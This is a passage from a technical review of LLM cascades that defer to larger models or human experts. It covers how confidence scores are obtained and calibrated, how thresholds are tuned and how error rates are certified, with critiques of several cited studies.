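Fanconi and van der Schaar also report "cumulative regret", but they define it as the running sum of system risk and subtract no comparison policy. In the example above, their measure would be 150, not 20. Regret against the best fixed thresholds levels off once the system has found them, but cumulative risk keeps rising by 0.13 per query because even the best thresholds allow some errors and require some reviews. Readers need the slope of the curve to tell whether the system improved, since a total of 150 could come from a system that never did or from one whose average loss fell from 0.17 over the first 500 queries to 0.13 over the last 500.

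Cumulative risk is still a fair way to compare two systems on the same queries, because subtracting the same comparison policy's risk from both would not change the difference between them. Fanconi and van der Schaar's plots can therefore show that their cascade had a lower total loss than either model alone. They can't show that learning was the reason, since a cascade might beat a single model without ever changing its thresholds. Running the same cascade with its thresholds frozen at their starting values would test whether learning helped. The workshop version compares the cascade only with the two single models, each of which also updates its abstention threshold. This comparison cannot by itself support the statement on their NeurIPS poster that online learning reduces cumulative regret.

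The sum may also make an overconfident model appear to perform better than it does. The loss being minimised scores each accepted answer by the model's confidence in it, not by whether it was right, and the plots may use the same loss.

### Checking a reported result

Evaluators often choose a threshold on the same questions they use to report accuracy. The reported accuracy is then too high because the threshold partly fits quirks of those questions. Burleigh did this, trying 99 thresholds on all 2,100 decisions, but also measured the effect. In five rounds, Burleigh chose the threshold on 80% of the decisions and tested it on the other 20%. The average kappa differed from the original by at most 0.002. Overfitting is a small risk with one threshold and 2,100 labels, but a greater one for an operator who fits three thresholds to 100 labels.

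Where possible, Burleigh's selection rule picked the cheapest threshold that kept kappa within 0.02 of the large model's. This favours thresholds that only just meet the limit, so the Claude cascade's shortfall of 0.017 is partly a product of the rule.

A reported difference also needs a confidence interval. Burleigh calculated one by repeatedly resampling the decisions and comparing the cascade with the large model on each sample. Because both systems are scored on the same decisions, differences in difficulty between samples largely cancel out. For the Claude cascade, the 95% interval for the change in kappa ran from −0.039 to +0.005. Burleigh rightly concludes that the data show no detectable loss. But the small model alone was only 0.036 behind the large one, which is also within the interval, so the cascade may have gained nothing from deferring. For Gemini, the interval ran from −0.042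 to −0.010, which is clear evidence of a loss.

Fanconi and van der Schaar's workshop paper is another example. For one set-up on MedQA, it reports a ΔIBC of +5.6% in the main text and −6.6% in the appendix. The standard error is 9.7 points in both places, so neither figure is evidence of a gain or a loss.

The cost of checking answers can erase much of a cascade's saving. In the earlier example, a 200-token question and 300-token answer cost 1,700 units on a base model with 1 billion parameters and 13,600 on a large model with 8 billion. A cascade that defers 40% of questions costs 7,140 units per question, 48% less than the large model alone. If the large model also checks every base answer by reading the question and answer and replying with a single token, yes or no, each check costs 8 × (500 + 5) = 4,040 units. That is more than twice the cost of the base answer, and it reduces the saving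 to 18%. Fanconi and van der Schaar include these checks in their costs. *AutoMix* treats competing methods' checks as free in one comparison, which favours those methods and makes its own lead more convincing.

The median response time doesn't show how long deferred decisions take. The Claude cascade cut the median by 61%, but it deferred only 7% of decisions, so its median was bound to be close to the small model's. Deferred decisions have to wait for both models. The slowest 5% of the cascade's responses took at least 8.2 seconds, compared with 2.9 seconds for the small model and 14.8 for the large one.

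Finally, many evaluations assume that the expert is always right. In the example with 93.8% overall accuracy, this assumption would raise the result to 97%. Using the expert's average accuracy may not solve the problem, because the system refers the hardest cases. Burleigh's three experts split two to one on 213 of the 2,100 decisions. On average, an individual expert agreed with the majority on 97% of all decisions but on only 67% of the split ones, because two of the three experts form the majority in each split. All three small models were less confident on the split decisions, so a cascade that abstained at low confidence would send a disproportionate share of them to a human.

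## Getting a confidence score that can be trusted

The thresholds in the earlier examples are based on the assumption that a confidence of 0.80 means an 80% chance of being right. Language models don't directly provide that probability, so an operator has to get a raw score from the model, then use questions with known answers to measure how often answers with that score are right.

### Where raw scores come from

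The easiest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. Fanconi and van der Schaar showed a model the question and the proposed answer in a new prompt and asked for a confidence between 0.0 and 1.0. Burleigh got the number in the same call as the answer. Each small model wrote a justification of at most 25 words, then its decision, then the probability (from 0 to 100) that the decision was correct. A model writes one token at a time, so this order lets it take the decision into account when it estimates the probability. Asking for a score works with any provider and adds only a few tokens.

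A finer-grained score comes from asking the model to check an answer and reply with a single token, YES or NO. Before it produces a token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The score uses only two of them:

score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO)).

If YES has a probability of 0.60 and NO has 0.20, the score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. On multiple-choice questions, the operator can skip the check and use the probability of the chosen option, as Zellinger and Thomson (2024) do in *Efficiently Deploying LLMs with Controlled Risk*. Both methods need token probabilities. According to Burleigh, Anthropic's interface doesn't provide them, and OpenAI's provides them for GPT-5.4 only when reasoning is switched off.

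Measuring agreement among repeated answers needs no such access. Saketos and colleagues have the model answer each question 20 times and group equivalent answers. The system returns the answer from the largest group, and the confidence score is that group's share of the 20 attempts. If the model picks metronidazole in 13 attempts at the warfarin question, the score is 0.65. Attempts without a readable answer count towards the 20 but not towards any group.

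The share of the largest group doesn't show how the other attempts were divided. If the other seven all answered rifampicin, the model has one strong rival answer, while a split of three, two and two suggests scattered mistakes. The margin between the two largest groups is 0.30 in the first case and 0.50 in the second. Entropy, a standard measure of spread, uses every group. For free text, the operator first has to group answers that mean the same thing, and the entropy of those groups is called semantic entropy.

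Repeated sampling is expensive at the bottom of a cascade. If a base call costs a tenth of a large-model call, 20 base answers cost twice as much as one large-model answer. Burleigh ruled out the method for this reason. It is easier to justify just before deferring to an expert. Even at 0.15 cents a call, 20 calls cost 3 cents, which is little to pay for a better decision about whether to request a $2 review.

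The last common source is the probability of the answer's text. Multiplying the probabilities of its tokens gives the probability of the sequence, though programs usually add the logarithms instead. This score penalises longer answers. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a 10-token answer scores 0.60 and a 100-token answer scores 0.006.

Averaging the logarithms removes the penalty, and both answers then score 0.95. But an average can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. Suppose 99 tokens of an answer have a probability of 0.99 each and the name of the drug has a probability of 0.30. The averaged score is 0.978, which is higher than if every token had a probability of 0.97. The score also falls when there are many good ways to word the same answer, because the model spreads its probability over all of them.

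### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence scores are calibrated when they match how often the answers are right, so about 80% of answers scored 0.8 should be right. They discriminate when right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. Scores can have either property without the other.

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. The evaluator sorts answers into bins by confidence and finds the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Suppose 100 answers have a confidence of 0.90 and 80 of them are right, while another 100 have a confidence of 0.60 and 55 are right. The calibration error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.075.

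If a model is right 80% of the time and always gives a confidence score of 0.80, its calibration error is zero, but any threshold defers either every question or none. A model that gives every right answer a score of 0.51 and every wrong one 0.50 is badly calibrated, but a threshold between the two scores would defer all the wrong answers and none of the right ones.

Evaluators measure discrimination with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Burleigh reports both measures for the three small models that marked school mathematics for Khan Academy.

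| Small model | AUROC | Calibration error | Distinct scores | Decisions deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.857 | 0.042 | 13 | 7% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.757 | 0.073 | 36 | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.678 | 0.097 | 3 | 13% |

The Gemini model's confidence scores were nearly constant. They averaged 0.99, while its accuracy was 89.5%, and that gap accounts for its whole calibration error. Subtracting 0.10 from every score would remove most of the error but would not help the cascade choose which decisions to defer. The scores did contain some information, since the model agreed with the experts much less on the decisions it deferred than on those it kept (kappa of 0.25 versus 0.83). But they were too coarse to use fully. Even the highest threshold Burleigh tried, 0.99, deferred only 13% of decisions.

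GPT-5.4-nano had the opposite bias, with an average confidence of 0.82 and an accuracy of 88%. Burleigh suggests that this underconfidence explains why its cascade deferred 47% of decisions. That seems unlikely, because Burleigh chose each threshold by trying all the options and comparing the results. If every score had been 0.06 higher, the best threshold would have been 0.06 higher too, and the cascade would have deferred the same decisions.

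A better explanation is that the GPT cascade had a larger gap to close and a less discriminating confidence score. GPT-5.4-nano trailed its large model by 0.093 in kappa, while Claude Haiku trailed its own by 0.036, and the selection rule aimed to bring each cascade to within 0.02. The 7% and 47% therefore reflect the gap between the models as well as the quality of the confidence scores. Underconfidence would be a serious problem for an operator who calculated the threshold from prices, as Chow's rule requires, because that calculation assumes the scores are accurate.

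Stated confidence seems to have improved with newer models. Burleigh cites earlier studies in which stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.513 for GPT-3, 0.627 for GPT-4 and above 0.7 for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3, though the tasks varied. Burleigh also cites a study of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, in which stated confidence did worse than token probabilities and small classifiers trained to predict errors. A very small open model therefore probably won't match Claude Haiku's result.

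Even Claude Haiku's score worked much less well on the 213 decisions that split the human experts. Its AUROC was 0.620 on these decisions, compared with 0.876 on unanimous ones, and Gemini's fell to 0.512, which is practically chance. Part of the fall comes from the labels, since a two-to-one majority is an unreliable label. The models were less confident on split decisions overall, but their scores did little to show which of these decisions they had got wrong.

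A cascade also needs the large model to do better on the questions it receives, and what is hard for a small model is often hard for a large one. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.819 on all decisions but only 0.471 on those that Haiku deferred. Haiku's own kappa on them was 0.211, so deferral still helped. Zellinger and Thomson express the condition as a formula. Compared with deferring the same share of questions at random, the error rate changes by

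Cov(deferral, large model's error) − Cov(deferral, base model's error),

where Cov is the covariance, which measures how strongly two events go together. Suppose a cascade defers 20% of questions. The base model is wrong on 10% of those it keeps and would be wrong on 50% of those it defers, and the equivalent figures for the large model are 5% and 30%. The covariances are 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.040 for the large model and 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.064 for the base model. The cascade therefore makes 2.4 fewer errors per 100 questions than random deferral would. If the large model's accuracy fell as steeply on hard questions as the base model's, the confidence score would gain nothing.

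### Fitting the scores to known answers

Platt scaling turns a raw score into a calibrated confidence with an S-shaped curve:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *b* × score)).

The operator takes answers known to be right or wrong and finds the *a* and *b* that make those outcomes most probable. This is logistic regression with a single input, and it needs few labels because it estimates only two numbers. As long as *b* is positive, a higher raw score always gives a higher confidence, so the ranking stays the same. Platt scaling can therefore correct overconfidence, but it can't improve the AUROC.

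Language models cause trouble for this method because their token probabilities crowd together near 1. Scores of 0.90, 0.99 and 0.999 may correspond to quite different accuracies, yet the last two differ by only 0.009. Zellinger and Thomson spread them out first. For scores of 0.5 or more, they replace the score *p* with

log(1 / (1 − *p*)),

which turns 0.90, 0.99 and 0.999 into 2.3, 4.6 and 6.9. Each extra nine now moves the score by the same amount.

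Suppose answers with scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 are right 60%, 75% and 85% of the time. A curve with *a* = −0.3 and *b* = 0.3 fits all three transformed scores. A curve fitted to the first two raw scores gives the third a confidence of 76% instead of 85%, because 0.99 and 0.999 are nearly the same number.

For YES/NO checks, where a score can also be close to 0, Zellinger and Thomson use a second formula below 0.5:

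log 2 − log(1 / *p*).

Fanconi and van der Schaar adopt the same pair of formulas, including a jump at 0.5 that was already in Zellinger and Thomson's paper. Just below 0.5 the second formula gives a value close to 0, but at 0.5 the first gives log 2, or 0.69. Zellinger and Thomson may have meant to subtract log 2 in the first formula as well, which would close the gap and make the two halves mirror each other around zero.

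The jump does little harm because the scores stay in order. With the curve above, a raw score of 0.49 becomes a confidence of 0.42, and a raw score of 0.51 becomes 0.48. These differ by about 5 points, when they should be almost equal. A raw score of exactly 1 is a bigger practical problem because its transformed value is infinite. Models that state their confidence can easily answer 100%, so the operator has to cap scores at a value such as 0.999.

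Zellinger and Thomson tested the transform on MMLU with 50 labelled questions, repeating the test at least 100 times with different samples. For the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, the calibration error fell from 0.111 with plain Platt scaling to 0.066 with the transform, a reduction of 40%, although they summarise the improvement as 50%. They also used the calibrated scores to predict which answers were right, and the share of these predictions that were correct rose from about 66% to 80% for all five models. This figure hardly varies between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, which is odd because the largest model gets far more MMLU questions right. The gain from the transform is plausible, but these figures are an unreliable basis for predicting how accurate a cascade's accepted answers will be.

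### Doubt about the answer and doubt about the curve

Platt scaling produces one curve, but with 100 labels many slightly different curves fit almost as well. Fanconi and van der Schaar keep all of them by using Bayesian logistic regression. They start with a normal distribution over *a* and *b* and give more weight to the pairs that fit the labels well. Each curve gives a probability that a new answer is right. The average of these probabilities is the answer's confidence, and their standard deviation is its uncertainty.

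The standard deviation measures uncertainty about the curve, not about the answer. After a million tosses of a fair coin, we are sure that the chance of heads is 0.5 but still can't predict the next toss. Similarly, a system can have good evidence that a certain kind of answer is usually wrong.

This matters because Fanconi and van der Schaar's cascade abstains when the standard deviation is high, regardless of the confidence. Suppose *a* + *b* × score has a standard deviation of 0.22 across the curves, which is realistic with 100 labels. The standard deviation of the confidence *p* is then about 0.22 × *p* × (1 − *p*). The table compares two rules on answers from the large model. The first abstains when the standard deviation is above 0.05, the starting value for Fanconi and van der Schaar's thresholds. The second is Chow's rule with the exam service's expert price of 0.25.

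| Confidence | Standard deviation | Rule based on standard deviation | Chow's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.020 | Return answer | Return answer |
| 0.50 | 0.055 | Abstain | Abstain |
| 0.30 | 0.046 | Return answer | Abstain |
| 0.10 | 0.020 | Return answer | Abstain |

The answer with a confidence of 0.30 goes to the user at an expected loss of 0.70, when sending it to a pharmacist would have meant a loss of 0.25. A threshold of 0.03 would catch this answer, but no threshold can return the answer with a confidence of 0.90 and stop the one with 0.10, because their standard deviations are equal. In practice, the spread of the curves varies with the score and is widest where there are few calibration examples, so real cases wouldn't fit this pattern exactly. Confidence below 0.25 should also be rare on questions with four options, where guessing is right a quarter of the time, but a confidence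 of 0.30 is quite possible on a hard medical question.

More labels make this rule worse. With 400 labels instead of 100, the standard deviations would be about half as large, and the system would accept even the answer with a confidence of 0.50 at the starting threshold. An operator would have to keep lowering the threshold as labels are added to stop the system from accepting answers that are as likely to be wrong as right.

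Chow's rule needs only the average *p* across the curves. Each curve puts the expected loss from returning an answer at 1 − *p*, so the overall expected loss is 1 minus the average *p*, however much the curves differ. The standard deviation of *p* is more useful for deciding where the system needs more labels. If it is high, the system will learn a lot from an expert's answer about how reliable similar answers are, which can justify a review that would not be worth its price for that answer alone. Saketos and colleagues use uncertainty about accuracy in this way when their system learns from experts.

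In Zellinger and Thomson's cascade, every model except the last has two confidence thresholds. It abstains if its confidence is below the lower threshold, passes the question to the next model if its confidence is between the two, and answers if its confidence is above the upper one. The priced rule produced the same pattern for the exam service. On MMLU, with three Llama 3 models, abstaining on 20% of questions cut the largest model's error rate by 30%.

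### Which model should check the answer

The large model can check the base model's answer instead of writing its own. In the earlier cost example, this check cost less than a full answer from the large model but more than twice as much as the base model's answer, so its benefit has to justify the added cost.

Fanconi and van der Schaar tested a cascade of two Llama models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and compared checks by the smaller model with checks by the larger one. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions from school science (ARC2-Easy and the harder ARC2-Challenge) and two from medical exams (MedQA from the United States and MedMCQA from India). The table shows ΔIBC, the cascade's relative gain in accuracy per unit of cost, with standard errors.

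| Checked by | Score | ARC2-Easy | ARC2-Challenge | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Stated number | −8.8 ± 16.4 | −13.2 ± 11.4 | −8.0 ± 9.5 | −9.9 ± 8.9 |
| Base model | YES/NO | −4.4 ± 16.7 | −5.2 ± 11.7 | −13.6 ± 9.3 | −4.8 ± 9.3 |
| Large model | Stated number | 38.6 ± 14.5 | 2.8 ± 11.1 | −4.1 ± 9.9 | −0.0 ± 9.1 |
| Large model | YES/NO | 118.3 ± 15.8 | 38.1 ± 13.7 | 5.6 ± 9.7 | −3.7 ± 9.2 |

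A YES/NO check by the large model more than doubled the gain per unit of cost on the easy science questions and raised it by over a third on the harder ones. On the medical questions there was no measurable gain. (The MedQA figure is the one that the appendix gives as −6.6.)

The base model's checks never showed a clear gain. Including the runs in which Fanconi and van der Schaar repeated each check five times, the base model has 16 results, which average −10%. An uninformative YES/NO score from the base model would give about −19% for a 200-token question and a 300-token answer if the cascade deferred half the questions. The 1-billion-parameter model's scores for its own answers were therefore of very little use.

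The same calculation makes the large model's medical results look better. A worthless check by the large model would give about −45%, because the operator would pay for an expensive check on every question. Results near zero suggest that the checks caught enough errors to offset their cost, but not enough to beat a random mix of the two models. One likely reason is that an 8-billion-parameter model is much better at school science than at medicine, and a model that can't answer a question is bad at judging another model's answer to it.

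Repeating the check five times had mixed results. For YES/NO checks, the repeats used Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network on each pass, and the scores were then averaged. On ARC2-Easy, this lowered ΔIBC from 118 to 98 when the large model did the checking. Averaging five stated numbers raised it from 39 to 50, a difference smaller than either standard error.

One result seems to count against calibration. The large model's stated confidence gave a ΔIBC of 168 ± 38 on ARC2-Easy with raw scores and 39 after calibration. On MedMCQA, the figures were 73 ± 33 and 0. Fanconi and van der Schaar conclude from the larger standard errors that raw scores are unstable. Another explanation is that the cascade in this test used confidence to set the probability of deferral instead of comparing it with a threshold. Suppose the cascade keeps each answer with a probability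 equal to its confidence, and the raw scores are 0.95 for right answers and 0.05 for most wrong ones. It then keeps nearly all the right answers and few of the wrong ones. If calibration corrects these scores to 0.70 and 0.30, the cascade keeps many more wrong answers and rejects more right ones. A threshold of 0.50 would give the same decisions with either set of scores. Calibration therefore does worse on this test because it pulls extreme scores towards the middle, which is what it should do when a model is overconfident.

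The wording of the check also matters. Zellinger and Thomson tried three prompts on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The model's verdicts were correct 79% of the time when it reasoned before replying Y or N, 74% when the prompt gave examples but no reasoning, and 73% when the prompt was a bare question. But the bare question worked best for abstention, and the error rate among accepted answers fell to zero at high abstention rates. After reasoning, nearly all the probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

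This probably happens because the model has already decided during its reasoning, so the final token only repeats that decision. A close decision then gets almost the same score as an obvious one. The finding is a warning for operators of current reasoning models, but it comes from one benchmark and from models released in 2024 or earlier. Burleigh's results don't settle whether it holds for current reasoning models, because the three small models ran with extended thinking switched off.

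### What agreement is worth

Saketos and colleagues measured how often answers were right at each level of agreement, using two Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. They used 8,792 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, about 9,100 competition problems from NuminaMath and 187,005 questions from MedMCQA. With 20 attempts per question, a score can take 21 values from 0 to 1.

On the mathematics problems, answers were generally more accurate when agreement was higher. The smaller model's scores on GSM8K were close to calibrated without any fitting. The larger model was right more often than its low scores implied and less often than its high scores implied, so it was not better calibrated than the smaller model despite being more capable.

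On MedMCQA, agreement was a much weaker sign that an answer was correct. When all 20 attempts gave the same answer, the 4-billion-parameter model was right 79% of the time and the 0.6-billion-parameter model 68% of the time. Below full agreement, accuracy hardly changed with the score.

Repeated sampling exposes mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next. Wrong answers to a mathematics problem tend to vary because a slip in a long calculation can lead to many different numbers. But a model that has learned a false fact about a drug may repeat it 20 times, and when a question has only four options, even unrelated mistakes often lead to the same answer. This would explain the difference between the subjects, though Saketos and colleagues did not test it.

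An expert price of 0.25 gives an abstention threshold of 0.75. Unanimous answers from the larger model are just accurate enough to meet it, but about a third of the smaller model's unanimous answers are wrong, so they fall short. If the smaller model is no more accurate at lower levels of agreement, as the curves suggest, a service with only that model and an expert should send every MedMCQA question to the expert. An operator who treated the agreement score as the probability of being correct would instead return the smaller model's unanimous answers as certain.

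The curves also have dips, where accuracy falls as agreement rises. Platt scaling can't reproduce a dip, because its curve only rises or only falls. Saketos and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating accuracy separately at each of the 21 levels, without assuming a shape for the curve. This requires many more labels, since 100 labelled questions would give fewer than five per level on average.

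The confidence levels with accuracy close to the threshold matter most and are the hardest to place on the correct side of it. Suppose 50 of an operator's 100 labelled questions have unanimous answers, and the true accuracy of such answers is 79%. The standard error of the estimate is about 6 points, so the operator can't tell whether the accuracy is above or below the 75% threshold. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take about 400 unanimous answers with known labels.

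## Setting the thresholds before deployment

Calibrated confidence scores still leave the operator to choose the cut-offs. If the exam service lets the base model abstain at once on hopeless questions, it has three to set: a deferral threshold and a lower abstention threshold for the base model, and an abstention threshold for the large one. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Collect questions with known answers, at random from the kind the service expects.
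2. Run both models on every question and record each answer's confidence, its cost and whether it was right.
3. Replay the cascade on these records with many combinations of thresholds, and keep the combination with the lowest system risk.
4. Freeze those thresholds and measure the system risk on labelled questions that played no part in the search.

In step 2 the large model has to answer even the questions that the base model finds easy, because otherwise the operator can't tell what a higher deferral threshold would have done. At 20 cents a call and $2 a review, 300 questions cost $60 in large-model calls, compared with $600 in pharmacist time for the labels. A second pharmacist should independently answer a sample of the questions to test the human tier, because if one pharmacist supplies all the labels, the records will show no pharmacist errors.

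Step 4 is necessary because the winner among thousands of combinations owes part of its score to luck.

### Why the thresholds depend on each other

The questions that reach the large model are harder for it than the average question. Zellinger and Thomson (2025) call this effect adverse selection in *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling*, and an operator who tests each model separately will miss it.

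Suppose the pharmacist has time for 80 questions in every 1,000. The operator tests the large model alone and finds that its confidence is below 0.70 on 190 of 1,000 questions. Since the cascade defers 400 of those questions to the large model, the operator expects 0.4 × 190 = 76 referrals. But the two models tend to have low confidence on the same questions, so 150 of the 190 could easily be among the 400 deferred. The pharmacist would receive about twice as many questions as planned.

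The deferral threshold has the same problem. In the earlier pricing example, the large model was right on 81.5% of the questions where the base model's confidence was 0.80. If the large model is right on 90% of all questions, an operator who uses that average will expect deferral to add 10 percentage points of accuracy on these questions, but it adds only 1.5.

A joint search avoids both mistakes because it replays the whole cascade on the same questions. Three thresholds with 40 candidate values each give 64,000 combinations, which a computer can check quickly from the records. A cascade of three models that can all abstain has five thresholds, which give over 100 million combinations.

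### Modelling the confidence scores

Zellinger and Thomson replace the search with a statistical model of how the confidence scores vary together. They first calibrate each language model's scores with logistic regression. Then they use a mixture of two beta distributions (flexible curves for quantities between 0 and 1) to describe how often each confidence level occurs, adding separate spikes at the lowest and highest values, where scores can pile up. GPT-4o Mini, for example, gave a raw score of exactly 1 on 45.7% of MMLU questions.

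A copula links the scores of successive models. It is a formula for how two quantities move together, whatever the distribution of each one on its own. Let *u* be the share of all questions on which the base model's confidence is below its deferral threshold, and *v* the share on which the large model's confidence is below its abstention threshold. The Gumbel copula, which Zellinger and Thomson use, gives the share of questions on which both happen:

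share = exp(−[(−ln *u*)^θ + (−ln *v*)^θ]^(1/θ)), with θ = 1 / (1 − τ).

Here τ is Kendall's rank correlation, the share of question pairs that the two models rank in the same order minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. If τ is 0, then θ is 1 and the formula reduces to *u* × *v*. For the exam service that is 0.40 × 0.19 = 0.076, or the 76 referrals the operator expected. If τ is 0.5, then θ is 2 and the share referred is 0.15, or 150 referrals. A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. On MMLU, τ between the largest Llama model and smaller ones rose from 0.21 for the model with 1 billion parameters to 0.57 for the one with 70 billion.

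For longer cascades, Zellinger and Thomson make a Markov assumption, that each model's confidence depends only on that of the model just before it. This was roughly true of cascades of Llama models and less so of cascades that mixed Llama, GPT and Qwen models.

The fitted curves give smooth formulas for accuracy and cost at any thresholds, so a standard optimiser can use the gradient of the loss instead of trying every combination. The predicted accuracy is the average calibrated confidence of the accepted answers. This treats a large-model confidence of 0.80 as an 80% chance of being right, even when the question was hard enough for the base model to defer it. That may be too optimistic if the calibration data covered all questions, so it is worth checking the large model's calibration on deferred questions alone.

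Zellinger and Thomson tested all 26 cascades that can be built from five Llama models, using about 300 labelled questions per benchmark for tuning. They measured the area under the curve of error against cost, where a smaller area is better. For cascades of three or more models, their method reduced the area by 2.0% compared with a fine grid search and by 4.3% compared with Bayesian optimisation, a general-purpose search method. For two models, it did about as well as either. An operator with two models and an expert can therefore use the simpler grid search.

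The method's advantage over grid search grew to 5.6% with at most 30 labelled questions, again for three or more models. However, Zellinger and Thomson chose these questions so that every model got some right and some wrong. An operator with only 30 labelled questions will not usually have such a sample. For example, the largest Llama model got 97.1% of GSM8K problems right, so 30 problems picked at random would have a 41% chance of including none of its mistakes.

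### Letting the base model abstain

Under the priced rule for three tiers, it can be cheapest to abstain before calling the large model. In *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025) extended the copula method to include abstention thresholds and tested how much abstaining early helps.

Early abstention can only save money if small models can predict which questions a large model would abstain on. Zellinger and colleagues found that small models can often identify a minority of these questions. In their hypothetical example, a large model abstains on 30% of questions, and the small model identifies a fifth of these, with four in five of its early abstentions correct. The system then abstains early on 7.5% of questions. If the small model costs a tenth as much as the large one, total cost falls by 6.75%, and the abstention rate rises from 30% to 31.5%.

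In their main experiment, Zellinger and colleagues used 16 pairs of models from the Llama, GPT and Qwen families. They tuned each pair twice, once with abstention at both models and once at the large model only. They repeated this over a grid of prices for model calls and abstentions, using about 300 questions for tuning and about 1,000 for testing. Their loss is the same as system risk. The benchmarks included XSum, in which models summarize news articles. The table shows the effect of early abstention on the test questions.

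| Benchmark | Loss | Error rate | Model cost | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −1.2% | −6.8% | −4.1% | +3.7 points |
| MedMCQA | −1.9% | −1.6% | −11.1% | +2.2 points |
| MMLU | −3.2% | −3.2% | −15.2% | +3.0 points |
| TriviaQA | +2.0% | −1.4% | −7.5% | +2.0 points |
| TruthfulQA | −1.7% | −2.4% | −19.7% | +2.5 points |
| XSum | −7.3% | −14.6% | −20.3% | +11.0 points |
| Average | −2.2% | −5.0% | −13.0% | +4.1 points |

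Of the four average percentages in the abstract, those for loss, error and cost are relative changes, while the one for abstention is an absolute change in percentage points. Zellinger and colleagues reported abstention this way because some of the systems they compared with never abstained, which leaves a relative change undefined.

Early abstention lowered the average error rate from 13.7% to 13.0%. If that rate counts errors per query, as the loss does, early abstention prevented about 7 errors per 1,000 queries and added 41 reviews, or roughly six extra reviews for each error prevented. These are averages over many prices, and an operator with expensive reviews would get thresholds that lead to fewer abstentions.

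XSum accounts for over half of the total improvement. Without it, the average reduction in loss is 1.2%. On TriviaQA, early abstention increased the loss on the test questions. A system can always ignore the extra threshold by setting it to zero, so with perfect tuning, early abstention could not increase the loss on the tuning questions. The increase on the test questions must therefore come from imperfect tuning. A likely reason is that the beta curves fitted TriviaQA worst of all the benchmarks when Zellinger and Thomson refitted them to the test data. GPT-4o Mini gave a raw score of exactly 0 or 1 on 76% of TriviaQA questions, and the pair of GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4o had the largest increase in loss on that benchmark, 17%.

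Most of the gains came when model calls were expensive and abstention was cheap. The exam service has the opposite prices, since a review costs ten times as much as a large-model call, so it should expect to gain very little.

### Certifying an error rate

Tuning finds thresholds that did well on a sample, but some operators need to promise a limit, such as an error rate of at most 5% among accepted answers. Suppose an operator fixes the thresholds, then checks 45 accepted answers to fresh questions and finds that all are right. If the true error rate were 5%, the probability of this result would be 0.95^45 = 9.9%, and it would be lower if the error rate were higher. The operator can therefore claim with 90% confidence that the error rate is at most 5%. To make the same claim, the operator needs 77 accepted answers if one is wrong and 105 if two are wrong.

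These are minimum numbers, and a good system can easily fail such a small test. If the true error rate is 2%, there is only a 40% chance that 45 answers contain no error. The exam service, with an error rate of 4%, would need about 750 accepted answers for a 50% chance of passing.

The calculation also assumes that the operator tests only one threshold. If the operator tests 100 and keeps the one with the highest coverage among those that pass, it is more likely that at least one unsafe threshold passes by luck. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 10% chance of a false pass by 100, so each threshold needs at least 135 error-free answers instead of 45.

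Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, avoid this by testing the thresholds in a fixed order. They start with the strictest and calculate an upper limit on its error rate from the accepted answers in a calibration set. If that limit is within the target, they move to the next threshold down. They stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed. Suppose every threshold from 0.83 down is unsafe. They can end up using one of these only if 0.83 passes its test, which has a probability of at most 10%, however many thresholds are on the list.

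An operator should start the list at a threshold that accepts enough calibration answers to be able to pass. With a 5% target, a threshold that accepts fewer than 45 fails even if all of them are right, and the procedure stops there.

In a cascade, Jung and colleagues apply the procedure to each model in turn, using only the calibration questions that earlier models passed on. They divide the permitted chance of failure equally between the models. With two models and a 10% overall chance of failure, each model gets 5%, and the minimum number of error-free answers each model needs rises from 45 to 59. If every model's accepted answers are within the target error rate, the cascade's are too, because the cascade's error rate is a weighted average of the models' error rates.

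Their models judged which of two texts people prefer, and a judgment counted as correct if it matched the human majority. The cascade started with Mistral-7B, moved to GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4 if the previous model was unsure, and abstained if GPT-4 was unsure too. To get each model's confidence score, they showed it sample verdicts from one annotator at a time and averaged its predictions over several annotators. On summaries of Reddit posts, they set a target of 90% agreement with 90% confidence and used 500 calibration examples. They repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data.

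| Method | Coverage | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, accepting any confidence of at least 0.90 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, lowest threshold that met the target on the calibration set | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade with fixed-order testing | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The third row shows a problem with step 3 of the usual procedure. A threshold that just meets a target on the calibration questions will miss it on new questions about half the time. Fixed-order testing solved this with only two points less coverage, although the cascade also used different models.

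On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, the cascade met a target of 85% agreement in 91.0% of splits, and GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the judgments. But each model ran five times per judgment, so the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every case. With one run per judgment, it cost about a third less than GPT-4, and coverage fell only from 63.2% to 60.9%.

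### Limits on average error

Before looking for thresholds, an operator can check how much abstention a target requires at the very least. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum for a system with error rate μ and a target of α as

(μ − α) / (1 − α).

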